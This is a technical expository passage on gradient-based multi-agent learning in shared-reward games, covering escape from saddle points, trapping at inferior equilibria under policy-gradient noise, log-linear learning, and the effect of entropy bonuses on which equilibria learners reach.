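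Sampling noise immediately creates such a difference. Suppose each agent estimates its gradient from one round by multiplying the reward by the derivative of the log-probability of its own action. At $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, if the agents match, the reward is zero and neither probability changes. If they differ, the agent that played $a$ raises its probability of $a$ by $2\eta$, and the other lowers its probability of $a$ by $2\eta$. Every rewarded round therefore moves the two probabilities apart, exactly along the growing direction.

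The same estimator also moves learners off the saddle of the 2-1-0 game. A round in which both play $a$ raises each learner's probability of playing $a$ by $6\eta$, and a round in which both play $b$ lowers it by $1.5\eta$. These changes average to zero, so with small steps the learners leave towards $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$ about equally often. Leaving the saddle guarantees reaching an optimum only in the XOR game, where both directions lead to one.

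### One policy for both agents

Designers often train one set of parameters for all agents, which pools their experience and speeds up learning. In the XOR game, a shared policy that plays $a$ with probability $\alpha$ earns $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, which is at most 1/2. Fu and colleagues prove this, and also prove that separate policies trained by stochastic gradient can learn an optimum.

Noise cannot break the tie in a shared policy. In a rewarded round one agent played $a$ and the other $b$, and adding their two gradient estimates gives

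$$\frac1\alpha-\frac1{1-\alpha}.$$

This always points towards $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and is zero there. The two updates that pushed separate learners apart now cancel. Deploying the shared policy without randomness is worse, because both agents then pick the same action every time and earn 0.

The loss grows with the number of agents. If four agents must choose four different actions, only 24 of the 256 joint actions succeed, and the best shared policy earns 0.094. In Fu and colleagues' experiments on this game, separate policies always settled on one successful arrangement.

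Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, describe the same problem with two taxis and two groups of passengers with different destinations. They prove that in a shared-reward game, any local optimum among symmetric policies is a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could gain by switching to another action, all the agents could shift a small probability to that action. As at a strict equilibrium, single switches would affect the expected reward more than joint ones, so the team would gain and the shared policy would not be a local optimum.

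A designer who has trained a shared policy to a local optimum therefore cannot improve the team by then training one agent separately, because at least two agents have to change. In the XOR game, for example, if agent 1 keeps playing at random, agent 2's gradient is zero whatever agent 2 does.

Emmons and colleagues also show when a coordinated change helps. Outside certain degenerate games, a symmetric local optimum remains a local optimum among all joint policies exactly when it is deterministic. To estimate how often symmetric optima are unstable, they generated random games with two to five players and two to five actions, and took the best symmetric policy from 20 optimisation runs on each game. Depending on the size of the game, that policy was mixed, and so unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases. In games built to reward choosing the same action, it was never mixed.

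Agents that share parameters can still behave differently if each receives a label, its own number, as an extra input. Fu and colleagues tested this on a game in which two agents must cross a narrow bridge from opposite ends, so one has to wait. Over three seeds, a shared policy without labels scored −0.64, while labelled policies and separate policies both reached the optimum of −0.48.

Full separation can hurt performance. On MMM2, a map with many agents in the StarCraft combat benchmark, fully separate policies won only 13% of games, compared with 91% for labelled policies and 92% for unlabelled ones. Fu and colleagues attribute the drop to the larger number of parameters. Symmetry is also less of an obstacle on this map, since agents that observe different situations can act differently under one policy.

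Separate randomness for each agent can also break the tie. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) applies structured random masks inside a shared network, and the agents solved every version of the XOR game they were trained on. But a network trained with two agents and three actions failed when a third agent joined. In MAT, the other method that solved all the trained versions, agents choose in a fixed order and each sees the earlier choices.

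### Why fully mixed equilibria are unstable

Both games illustrate the theorem from *Gradient play in stochastic games* that every fully mixed equilibrium of a Markov potential game is a saddle unless the potential is constant. This is because each agent at a fully mixed equilibrium is indifferent between all its actions, so a small change by agent 1 alone leaves the potential unchanged. If the equilibrium were a local maximum, the new joint policy would be one too, and hence another fully mixed equilibrium. Agent 2 could then change its policy without affecting the potential, and so on through all the agents. The potential would be constant throughout a neighbourhood, and therefore everywhere.

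The theorem does not say how steep the way out is. As a worked illustration, let three agents earn 1 if an even number of them play $b$, and 0 otherwise. With $u_i$ for agent $i$'s deviation from playing $a$ half the time, the expected reward is

$$J=\tfrac12+4u_1u_2u_3.$$

Uniform play is a saddle, but the reward has no curvature there in any direction, because it changes only when all three agents deviate. If each agent starts 0.001 above 1/2 and $\eta=0.01$, they need about 25,000 updates to reach a deviation of 0.1. The same growth takes 156 updates in the 2-1-0 game.

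The theorem also doesn't cover partly mixed equilibria. In Boutilier's game, learners that use exact gradients and direct parameterization reach the plateau if they start near uniform play and, unlike softmax learners, never leave it.

### Almost never converging to a saddle

A saddle is strict if the objective curves upwards in at least one direction, as at the mixed equilibria of the 2-1-0 and XOR games. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) prove that gradient learning from a random start has probability zero of converging to a given strict saddle, provided the step size is below $1/L$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradient can change. In the 2-1-0 game $L=3$, so the limit is 1/3.

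Near the saddle, all starting policies that converge to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the policy space, so the surface has zero volume. The step-size condition makes the update invertible, meaning no two policies lead to the same next policy. Tracing the surface back through earlier updates therefore cannot turn it into a region with positive volume. The surface is the line $p+q=\tfrac23$ in the 2-1-0 game and the diagonal in the XOR game.

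Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018), in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games*, extend this to agents with different objectives and different step sizes. For exact gradients they require:

- objectives that are twice continuously differentiable;
- step sizes below $1/L$, where $L$ now bounds how fast the combined vector of the agents' own gradients can change;
- an open, convex set of parameters that the updates never leave.

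The last condition excludes the direct parameterisation, where projection can send many policies to the same corner. The 2-1-0 game doesn't need the theorem, because its basins are already known exactly. Softmax has no projection, but adding the same number to all of an agent's logits leaves its policy unchanged, so its saddles form continuous sets. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the single-objective result to saddles that aren't isolated.

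For noisy gradients, Mazumdar and colleagues assume unbiased estimates with bounded variance, parameters that stay bounded, and a common step size that shrinks over time. The step sizes must sum to infinity, but their squares must have a finite sum. The noise must also have a minimum strength in every direction of each agent's own parameters. Under these assumptions, the learners almost surely avoid strict saddles.

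The noise condition applies to each agent separately, so it does not ensure that identical learners become different. If both agents in the XOR game receive the same random disturbance at every update, each agent's noise meets the condition, but identical learners stay identical and still approach $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. A designer could cause this accidentally by giving every agent the same random seed.

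Avoiding saddle points does no harm in a finite shared-reward game, because the optimum is never a saddle. In games without a potential, however, it can keep learners away from the only equilibrium worth reaching. Mazumdar and colleagues sampled control problems in which two agents with different objectives steer the same system. For some settings, about a quarter of the sampled problems had a global Nash equilibrium that was a strict saddle.

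### Leaving a saddle quickly

None of these theorems limits how long learners spend near a saddle. A step size of $0.01/t$ at update $t$ meets the conditions for noisy learning, but the steps shrink so fast that a deviation of 0.001 in the 2-1-0 game would need about $10^{66}$ updates to grow to 0.1. Sampling noise would typically carry the learners about 0.03 from the saddle, but growing from there to 0.1 would still take around $10^{17}$ updates.

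With a constant step size and a single saddle, a random start is very unlikely to cause a long delay. To stay near the 2-1-0 saddle for 10,000 updates at $\eta=0.01$, learners would have to start within about $10^{-129}$ of the line $p+q=\tfrac23$. Long delays therefore require something that steers learners towards saddles.

In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) construct a smooth function of $d$ variables on which gradient descent passes $d$ saddles in turn. While it leaves one saddle, it moves closer to the line that leads into the next, so each escape takes longer than the last by a constant factor. If that factor were 2, the twentieth escape would take over 500,000 times as long as the first. From a random starting point, gradient descent almost surely never converges to a saddle, but the total time is still exponential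 in $d$.

Perturbed gradient descent avoids the build-up. When the gradient is small and the method has not recently added noise, it moves the parameters to a random point in a small ball around their current position, then resumes ordinary updates. This move restores some distance from the saddle along the growing direction, so each saddle of Du and colleagues' function takes about the same time to leave.

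Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, prove a general bound on the number of updates this method needs to find a point where the gradient is at most $\epsilon$ and no direction curves more than slightly towards improvement. The bound grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, and depends only logarithmically on the number of parameters. When the gradients are noisy, *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) gives a bound that grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. Independent agents cannot observe the length of the joint gradient, which triggers the random move, but they can add separate noise on a fixed schedule.

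Ordinary sampling noise may be enough to free learners from a saddle point. Hu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent*, model noisy learning with a small constant step size $\eta$ as a continuous random process. In this model, the number of updates needed to leave a saddle is proportional to $\eta^{-1}\log\eta^{-1}$, so cutting the step size from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the escape take about 15 times as many updates. The time needed to leave a local optimum grows exponentially in $1/\eta$. Hu and colleagues caution that this does not prove the rate for the actual updates, because they justify the approximation only over a fixed time span.

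### Persistent noise and pure strategies

Noise that never fades can push agents away from mixed policies even where leaving wouldn't increase their reward. Suppose a softmax agent has two equally good actions, and random errors accumulate in the difference between their logits. The difference wanders without limit, and when it is large, softmax makes the agent play one action almost all the time. Once the difference has a standard deviation of 10, the agent plays one of the actions more than 99% of the time in about 65% of runs. At a standard deviation of 100, it does so in 96% of runs.

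*The Impact of Uncertainty on Regularized Learning in Games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) proves a general version for one-state games. Each agent keeps a running score for each action, adding up the action's average reward plus random shocks, and chooses a policy that balances these scores against a penalty for extreme probabilities. With an entropy penalty, this is the continuous-time form of softmax natural gradient. The theorem doesn't cover direct projected learners, because it requires a penalty that becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero.

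If the noise has a minimum variance in every direction, every agent comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy in finite time, in any game and at any noise level. For two actions and an entropy penalty, the bound on the expected time to come within $\varepsilon$ of a pure strategy is exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$, so it gives little idea of the actual time.

An agent that comes close to a pure strategy may not stay there. But Cauvin and colleagues show that if the joint policy converges and the penalty is bounded, the limit must be a pure Nash equilibrium. This also rules out some plateaus of partly mixed equilibria as limits. In their entry deterrence game, about half of the noiseless starts converge to policies that are not pure, and even slight noise makes that impossible. Matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, has no pure equilibrium, so the noisy learners never settle. *Effects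 of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (Sanders, Galla and Shapiro, 2011) uses the same game to illustrate the general instability of mixed equilibria under gradient-type updates.

The result depends on where the noise enters. Cauvin and colleagues add it to the scores, and a single joint policy is then stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium. In the 2-1-0 game this rules out the saddle, but both $(a,a)$ and $(b,b)$ remain stable. In an older model, where agents imitate one another and noise perturbs their payoff comparisons, strong enough noise makes every pure joint policy stable, including those that are not equilibria.

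## At a strict equilibrium: why sampling noise rarely frees the learners

A tiny disturbance is enough to move learners off the mixed equilibrium of the 2-1-0 game because the gradient amplifies it, but at $(b,b)$ the gradient opposes such a disturbance. Both derivatives equal −1 there, so under the direct parameterisation an exact update with step size $\eta$ takes each agent's probability of playing $a$ from zero to $-\eta$, and the projection returns it to zero. Projected ascent on the game that Zhang and colleagues use therefore never leaves $(b,b)$, whatever the step size.

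Sampling changes nothing if the agents follow these policies exactly, because agents that always play $b$ never sample a round in which anyone plays $a$. Noise can help them escape the equilibrium only if they keep exploring.

### Noisy learners close to a strict equilibrium

Giannou and colleagues study learners that do explore. Each agent plays one episode, adds up its rewards to a total $R_i$, and estimates its gradient with REINFORCE, the standard policy-gradient estimator:

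$$\hat v_i=R_i\sum_t\nabla_{\pi_i}\log\hat\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid s_t).$$

The estimate is correct on average, but the bound on its variance is inversely proportional to the agent's smallest action probability, so it grows without limit as the policy approaches a corner. The agents therefore play a mixture $\hat\pi_i$ that follows the learned policy with probability $1-\varepsilon_n$ and picks a uniformly random action otherwise. This exploration keeps the variance below a constant multiple of $1/\varepsilon_n$ but introduces a bias of at most a constant multiple of $\varepsilon_n$.

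Both the step size and the exploration shrink over the episodes $n$, as $\eta/(n+m)^p$ and $\varepsilon/(n+m)^r$, with

$$1-p<r<2p-1.$$

The left inequality keeps the accumulated bias finite, and the right one keeps the accumulated variance finite. Both can hold only if $p>2/3$, and the theorem also requires $p\le1$. Under these conditions, every strict equilibrium has a neighbourhood from which the learners converge to it with probability at least $1-\delta$. The designer can make $\delta$ as small as they like by reducing $\eta$. The theorem applies to $(b,b)$ as well as $(a,a)$.

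Some failure probability has to remain, because an unusual run of estimates can always carry the learners out of the basin. At $(b,b)$, such a run would help the team. Suppose both agents have learned to play $b$ and explore with a constant $\varepsilon=0.1$, so that each plays $a$ in 5% of rounds. They both play $a$ about once in 400 rounds. When they do, the estimator multiplies the reward of 2 by $1/0.05$, which raises each learned probability of $a$ by $40\eta$.

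With a constant step size of 0.01, one such round raises both agents' probabilities of playing $a$ from 0 to 0.4, past the boundary at $p+q=2/3$, and they usually go on to $(a,a)$. If both explore $b$ at $(a,a)$, those probabilities fall only from 1 to 0.8. With a step size of 0.001, a round in which both explore $a$ raises the probabilities from 0 to only 0.04, and about forty ordinary rounds undo the increase. The agents would need several such rounds close together to escape.

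Noise can free two direct learners quickly if the step size is large relative to the exploration rate. Giannou and colleagues' schedule rules this out in the long run by making $r$ smaller than $p$. The step size then shrinks faster than the exploration rate, so each lucky round moves the learners less than the one before.

With the usual projection, such rounds still lift the policies slightly off the corner. A modified projection prevents this. Each agent keeps an unprojected running total of its gradient steps and plays the valid policy nearest to that total. At $(b,b)$ the steps average about −1 times the step size, so the total drifts far below zero. If it has reached −5, a jump of 0.4 leaves it at −4.6 and the policy stays at exactly zero. Giannou and colleagues prove that, with the same high probability, the learners then reach the equilibrium exactly after finitely many episodes and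 stay there. *Gradient play in stochastic games* had proved convergence in finitely many steps only for exact gradients.

### Large steps: the first match decides

Softmax learners explore without any added randomness, since their probabilities never reach zero. The next worked illustration gives each of two agents the REINFORCE update, with no baseline subtracted from the reward, and starts them at uniform play. Let $z$ be an agent's logit for $a$ minus its logit for $b$. After each round, $z$ changes as follows:

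| Round | Change in $z$ for each agent |
|---|---|
| Both play $a$ | $+4\eta(1-p)$ |
| Both play $b$ | $-2\eta p$ |
| Mismatch | 0 |

The agents start with equal policies and every rewarded round changes both by the same amount, so $p=q$ throughout.

With tiny steps, the random changes average out and the agents follow the exact gradient to $(a,a)$. At $\eta=0.01$, a diffusion approximation gives a chance of less than one in ten million of ending at $(b,b)$. At $\eta=0.1$, the chance is a few per cent.

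At $\eta=5$, the first rewarded round determines which equilibrium the learners reach. If both agents play $a$ in that round, $z$ rises to 10 and each plays $a$ with probability 0.99995 from then on. If both play $b$, $z$ falls to −5 and the probability of $a$ drops to 0.007. These two outcomes are equally likely at uniform play, so the learners end at the inferior equilibrium in about half of all runs, even though following the exact gradient from the same start leads to the optimum.

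The agents could still recover from a first match on $b$ by playing $a$ together once, which would raise $z$ by about 20. But each further match on $b$ lowers the probability of $a$ a little more. After $k$ such matches it is about

$$p_k\approx\frac{1}{149+10k},$$

so it falls roughly as $1/k$. The chance that both play $a$ in the same round is $p_k^2$, and these chances have a finite sum:

$$\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{1}{(149+10k)^2}\approx0.0007.$$

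With probability of about 99.93%, the agents never play $a$ together again.

Smaller steps make this outcome less likely but cannot rule it out. For any constant $\eta$, a long enough run of early matches on $b$ takes the agents across the boundary, after which $p_k$ falls roughly as $1/(2\eta k)$. The squares of $p_k$ still have a finite sum, so the agents have a positive probability of staying at $(b,b)$ forever.

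### Why a single learner recovers

Consider one softmax learner choosing between $a$, which pays 2, and $b$, which pays 1, with the same update and step size. If it happens to play $b$ first, its probability of $a$ drops to the same 0.7% and then declines along the same curve. This learner needs only its own draw of $a$, though, and

$$\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{1}{149+10k}=\infty.$$

It is therefore certain to try $a$ again eventually, and the first try puts it back on course. Half of such learners try $a$ within about 15,000 rounds, but a third still have not after a million.

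Theory for single learners supports this. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (Mei, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proves that in a bandit, a one-state problem with a single learner, softmax REINFORCE converges to the best action with probability 1 if the step size is constant and small enough. This works for two reasons. The variance of the gradient estimate shrinks as the policy becomes deterministic, so the step size doesn't have to shrink. And no action's probability can decay faster than about $1/t$, so the learner samples every action infinitely often.

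*Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to every constant step size, assuming that no two actions have the same average reward. The proof first shows that the learner cannot settle on one action and stop trying the rest. Suppose it did. An action is sampled only finitely often exactly when the sum of its probabilities over time is finite, so the other actions' probabilities would have a finite sum. This sum limits how far the chosen action's logit can rise, because each update to that logit is proportional to the combined probability of the other actions. All logits would then stay bounded, so every action would keep a minimum probability and the learner would keep sampling all of them, a contradiction.

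*Small steps no more* ran experiments with four actions whose average rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. Earlier theory allowed a step size of only about 0.00007 for this problem. At step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs converged quickly. After a million rounds, one run in ten was still stuck at a step size of 100, and three in ten at 1,000. These delays fit the calculation above, in which a learner eventually recovers but may take an extremely long time.

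In the two-agent game, each agent still tries $a$ infinitely often, since $\sum_k p_k$ is infinite. But after some point the two agents never try it at the same time, so every trial gives a reward of 0. The second part of the single-learner proof ranks the actions by their average rewards and eliminates the worse ones in turn. This assumes that each action's average reward is fixed, but here it depends on what the partner plays, and when the partner almost always plays $b$, the better action is $b$.

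Natural policy gradient also does not help learners that see only their own samples. *Small steps no more* restates the known result that, with constant step sizes, even a single learner using this method can commit to a bad action so quickly that it never tries another.

### Noise that does not fade

Outside reinforcement learning, noise can keep moving a learner between local optima forever. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, study gradient learning with a constant step size and noise that persists at every point. The parameters never settle, so the natural question is where they spend their time. The long-run probability of being near a set of stationary points $i$ is approximately proportional to

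$$\exp(-E_i/\eta).$$

This has the form of a Boltzmann distribution, with the step size as temperature and $E_i$ as energy. When the step size is small, the learner spends almost all its time at the points with the lowest energy, and each saddle is exponentially less likely than some local optimum.

If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere, a point with return $J_i$ has energy $-2J_i/\sigma^2$, up to a constant, so the global optimum has the lowest energy. If the noise varies from place to place, it may not. For example, take a smooth landscape with peaks of height 2 and 1 and a pass of height 2/3 between them, the heights in the 2-1-0 game. Leaving the higher peak requires a descent of 4/3, and leaving the lower one requires a descent of 1/3. Suppose the variance is constant on each side of the pass. The energy barrier to leaving a peak is then twice the descent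 divided by the variance on that side. If the variance on the higher peak's side is more than four times that on the lower peak's side, the learner spends most of its time at the lower peak.

A favourable long-run distribution helps little if the learner takes too long to reach it. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues later proved, in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes* (2025), matching upper and lower bounds of about $\exp(E/\eta)$ on the average time to reach the global optimum. Here $E$ depends on the starting point, the landscape and the noise, and it is zero from every starting point only if there are no inferior local optima. Hu and colleagues had found the same exponential dependence for a continuous approximation to noisy learning, but these bounds apply to the updates themselves.

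For the two-peaked landscape with $\sigma=1$, $E$ is 2/3. If we ignore factors that grow more slowly, the escape takes about 800 updates at a step size of 0.1, 600,000 at 0.05 and $10^{29}$ at 0.01.

With more than two peaks, the time to reach the optimum depends on the worst trap the learner might fall into on the way, even one in the opposite direction from the optimum. Azizian and colleagues' 2025 example is a minimisation problem with three valleys in a row. The learner starts in the middle valley. The deepest valley is on one side, and the valley on the other side is also deeper than the middle one. Runs that enter this other valley dominate the average time. Over 500 runs at each step size, the logarithm of the time rose in proportion to $1/\eta$, and a line with the predicted slope fitted the data with an $R^2$ of 0.97.

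### Why policy-gradient noise is different

These results assume that the noise has some variance in every direction at every point, which is not true of sampling noise in softmax learning. At uniform play in the 2-1-0 game, the average squared change in $z$ per round is $1.25\eta^2$. When both agents play $a$ 1% of the time, it is only $0.002\eta^2$, and it approaches zero as the policies approach $(b,b)$. In Azizian and colleagues' terms, the system cools as it nears a corner. Mei and colleagues can dispense with shrinking step sizes because of this same property. A single learner benefits because it still tries every action infinitely often, but two learners may get stuck at the wrong equilibrium.

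The theorems also require an unconstrained parameter space in which the objective becomes arbitrarily bad far from the origin. This condition keeps the learner in a region it can explore repeatedly. Under softmax, the strict equilibria lie at infinite logits, so the learner can move towards one forever. Under the direct parameterisation, the space has corners, where the gradient need not be zero. The theorems therefore do not apply to either kind of learner without changes, such as an entropy bonus that keeps the logits finite.

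### Log-linear learning: one mistake is enough

Log-linear learning is a rule from game theory whose noise never fades and which does favour the best equilibrium. The agents hold definite actions instead of probabilities. At each step one randomly chosen agent revises. It learns what each of its actions would earn against the others' current actions, and chooses with probability

$$\frac{\exp(U_i(a_i,a_{-i})/T)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp(U_i(a_i',a_{-i})/T)},$$

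where $U_i$ is its reward and the temperature $T$ sets how often it makes mistakes.

Under log-linear learning in a one-state potential game, the long-run probability of a joint action $a$ is proportional to $\exp(\Phi(a)/T)$. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) defines a joint action as stochastically stable if its long-run probability stays positive in the limit as the noise goes to zero. Under log-linear learning, only the maximisers of the potential are stochastically stable. In the 2-1-0 game, for example, an agent loses 1 by leaving the strict equilibrium $(b,b)$, so it does this by mistake with probability of about $e^{-1/T}$ per revision. It loses 2 by leaving the other strict equilibrium, $(a,a)$, so the probability of that mistake is about $e^{-2/T}$, which becomes negligible by comparison as $T$ falls.

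A single mistake can be enough to escape from $(b,b)$. Once one agent has switched to $a$, it holds that action until its next revision. If its partner revises first, $a$ now yields the partner a reward of 2, so the partner almost certainly switches too. The two agents are equally likely to revise next, so about half of all mistakes lead to $(a,a)$. Policy-gradient agents, by contrast, draw new actions every round, so both have to draw $a$ in the same round.

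The average time from $(b,b)$ to $(a,a)$ follows from the transition probabilities:

| Temperature | Revisions needed on average | Long-run average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 | 1.82 |
| 0.2 | 300 | 1.993 |
| 0.1 | 44,000 | 1.99995 |
| 0.05 | 970 million | 1.999999998 |

Lowering the temperature from 0.2 to 0.05 adds less than 0.007 to the long-run reward but multiplies the waiting time by more than three million. At a temperature of 0.05, agents that start at $(b,b)$ have a 99% chance of still being trapped there after ten million revisions, although the long-run distribution gives $(b,b)$ a probability of only two in a billion.

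Ferraioli and Ventre (2012), in *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games*, study such temporary resting states in potential games with many players, where the potential keeps roughly the same shape as players are added. From any start, the agents approach a distribution, and they do so quickly if the temperature is not too low. The distribution then stays nearly unchanged for a number of steps that grows faster than any power of the number of players, so an observer could easily mistake it for the final one.

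The long-run distribution also does not determine the path learning takes to reach it. Jaleel and Shamma compare log-linear learning with Metropolis learning, in which the revising agent considers one random action. The agent switches if that action is at least as good as its current one. If the action is worse, the agent switches with a probability that falls exponentially with the loss. Both rules have the same long-run distribution, but Metropolis learning requires less information. In the 2-1-0 game at $T=0.2$, it takes about 600 revisions to escape, twice as many as log-linear learning, because in half of the revisions the agent draws the action it is already using. In larger games, the extra information does not guarantee that log-linear learning reaches the potential maximiser sooner.

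### Bounds on the time to the best equilibrium

Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, give the first bound on how long log-linear learning takes in a general one-state potential game. With $N$ players, $A\ge4$ actions each and a potential between 0 and 1, the required number of revisions grows as

$$N^2A^5e^{4/T},$$

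apart from logarithmic factors. The temperature must be low enough for the long-run average potential to come within $\epsilon$ of its maximum.

That requirement makes the time exponential in the number of players, because the number of poor joint actions grows exponentially. In the $n$-agent version of the 2-1-0 game, only unanimous play earns anything. At a temperature of 0.2, ten agents spend 95% of their time at the optimum in the long run. With twenty agents, there are more than a million mismatched joint actions, and the optimum's share drops to 2%. To raise that share, the designer would have to lower the temperature, which makes every escape slower. Maddux and colleagues note that no rule can avoid this exponential growth in general, since finding a potential maximiser is an NP-complete problem. If the players are interchangeable, their bound grows only as a power of the number of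 players.

For small games the bound is very loose. Suppose two agents have four actions each, and both receive a reward of 1 if they match on one particular action, 0.5 if they match on another, and 0 otherwise. For a result within 0.1 of the optimum, the theorem requires a temperature of about 0.08 and guarantees success after about $10^{26}$ revisions. A direct calculation gives an average escape time from the inferior equilibrium of about 600 revisions.

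Log-linear learners also need more information than policy-gradient learners, which see only the reward of the action they took. Maddux and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a variant in which the revising agent compares only two actions, and show that small errors in the observed rewards do little harm. The other agents must still keep their actions fixed while one revises, which takes some coordination.

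When agents have different rewards, the potential maximiser may be worse for some of them than another equilibrium. In an example from the same paper, one equilibrium gives the two players rewards of 5 and 2, and the other gives them 1 and 4. The potential is higher at the first, so log-linear learning favours it even though the second player prefers the other.

### The price of exploring forever

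Policy-gradient agents can preserve a chance of joint escape by playing random actions a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the time. The next table shows two results for the $n$-agent game with this exploration: the average reward once all agents have learned to play $a$, and how often agents who have all learned $b$ try $a$ together.

| Share of random play | Reward, 2 agents | Rounds per joint trial, 2 agents | Reward, 5 agents | Rounds per joint trial, 5 agents |
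|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.63 | 100 | 1.18 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 1.81 | 400 | 1.55 | 3.2 million |
| 2% | 1.96 | 10,000 | 1.90 | 10 billion |

For small $\varepsilon$, the loss of reward is proportional to $\varepsilon$, but the frequency of joint trials is proportional to $\varepsilon^n$. Two agents can therefore escape $(b,b)$ by exploring, with a tolerable loss of reward, whereas five agents would lose almost a quarter of their reward to get one joint trial every few million rounds.

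The designer can keep this drawback from being permanent by reducing exploration and the step size towards the end of training. To speed up convergence near an equilibrium, Giannou and colleagues suggest a constant step size for a sufficient part of the training budget, followed by steps that shrink as $1/n$ for the rest. In a game with several equilibria, any chance of escape comes during the constant phase, and the shrinking phase then keeps the agents in whichever basin they occupy.

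Learning with a constant step size does not converge in general. In *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025) show that, under persistent noise, agents with a constant step size stay concentrated around an equilibrium in strongly monotone games. In these games the agents' gradients pull any two joint policies towards each other, so there is only one equilibrium. The 2-1-0 game has three, so the guarantee does not cover it. In games of pure conflict, the agents can drift away from equilibrium. Lotidis and colleagues add that shrinking the step size restores convergence in strongly monotone games, but usually slows learning "to a crawl".

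Because the escape time grows exponentially in $1/\eta_n$, the step size $\eta_n$ must shrink very slowly for escapes to continue. Suppose the noise persists and the chance of escape at update $n$ is about $e^{-E/\eta_n}$. If $\eta_n$ shrinks as any positive power of $1/n$, these chances have a finite sum, so escapes eventually stop. If $\eta_n=E/\ln n$, the chance is about $1/n$ and the sum is infinite. But this schedule takes about 22,000 updates to reduce the step size to $E/10$, and about 485 million to reduce it to $E/20$.

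## Entropy bonuses: when they remove the inferior equilibrium and what they cost

Sampling noise disturbs the learners' path but leaves the average gradient as it was, so $(b,b)$ remains a place where they can settle. An entropy bonus changes the gradient itself. The entropy of agent $i$'s policy in a state is

$$H(\pi_i)=-\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i)\ln\pi_i(a_i),$$

which is zero if the agent always plays the same action and largest if it plays all actions equally often. The designer adds each agent's entropy to the objective with a weight $w$. Even learners with exact gradients then climb a different function, whose peaks may lie elsewhere or disappear.

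### How strong a bonus the 2-1-0 game needs

With the bonus, the objective of the coordination game is $J_w=1-p-q+3pq+w\,[H(p)+H(q)]$, and agent 1's derivative is

$$\frac{\partial J_w}{\partial p}=3q-1-w\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The last term grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero, so $(b,b)$ is no longer stationary for any positive $w$. However, a weak bonus only moves the inferior peak, which is at $p=q\approx0.00005$ when $w=0.1$.

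At a stationary point, each agent plays each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{average reward}/w)$. Game theorists call such a joint policy a logit quantal response equilibrium, a concept McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) equivalently defines it as a joint policy in which no agent can raise the sum of its reward and its weighted entropy by changing its policy alone. Log-linear learning uses the same formula with $w$ as the temperature, but its agents respond to the others' current actions instead of their policies.

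*Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion* (Osawa, 2026) describes these points as Nash equilibria of a game with altered payoffs, using the 2-1-0 payoffs as an example. An action that an agent plays with probability $x$ earns an extra $-w\ln x$, which is $4.6w$ for an action played 1% of the time and $0.01w$ for one played 99% of the time.

$J_w$ is concave, and so has a single peak, whenever $w\ge 3/4$, because its second derivative in each agent's own probability is at most $-4w$ and its cross derivative is 3. At $w=3/4$ that peak is at $p=q\approx0.91$, where the team earns 1.66 instead of 2.

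Calculating the stationary points shows that concavity is a stronger condition than the learners need. Every stationary point has $p=q$, because each agent's best response rises with the other's probability of playing $a$.

| $w$ | $p$ at the inferior peak | Reward there | Equal starts above this reach the better peak | $p$ at the better peak | Reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |
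| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99995 | 1.9998 |
| 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.999 | 1.995 |
| 0.4 | none | – | all | 0.993 | 1.97 |
| 0.75 | none | – | all | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| 1 | none | – | all | 0.80 | 1.33 |

At $w\approx0.32$, the inferior peak merges with the saddle and vanishes, while the team's reward at the better peak is still 1.99. Removing the inferior peak therefore lowers the team's reward by less than 1%, while making the objective concave lowers it by 17%. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) describes the same kind of change for a related learning rule, where only one stable solution remains above a critical exploration rate.

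Learners escape slowly when the weight is just above the threshold, because the derivatives are still tiny where the peak used to be. With $w=0.33$ and a step size of 0.01, direct learners that start next to $(b,b)$ need roughly 640 updates to bring both probabilities up to 1/3, compared with about 45 at $w=0.75$.

### Lowering the bonus again

The designer can recover the lost reward by lowering $w$ once the learners have left the inferior equilibrium. At the peak for $w=3/4$, where $p=q=0.91$, the bonus pulls both probabilities towards 1/2. Lowering $w$ weakens this pull, so both rise. For every $w$ there is exactly one peak with $p$ and $q$ above 1/2, and it moves steadily to $(1,1)$ as $w$ falls to zero. Learners that follow it end at $(a,a)$. In this game the designer could also switch the bonus off at once, since $p+q=1.82$ is far above the boundary at $p+q=2/3$.

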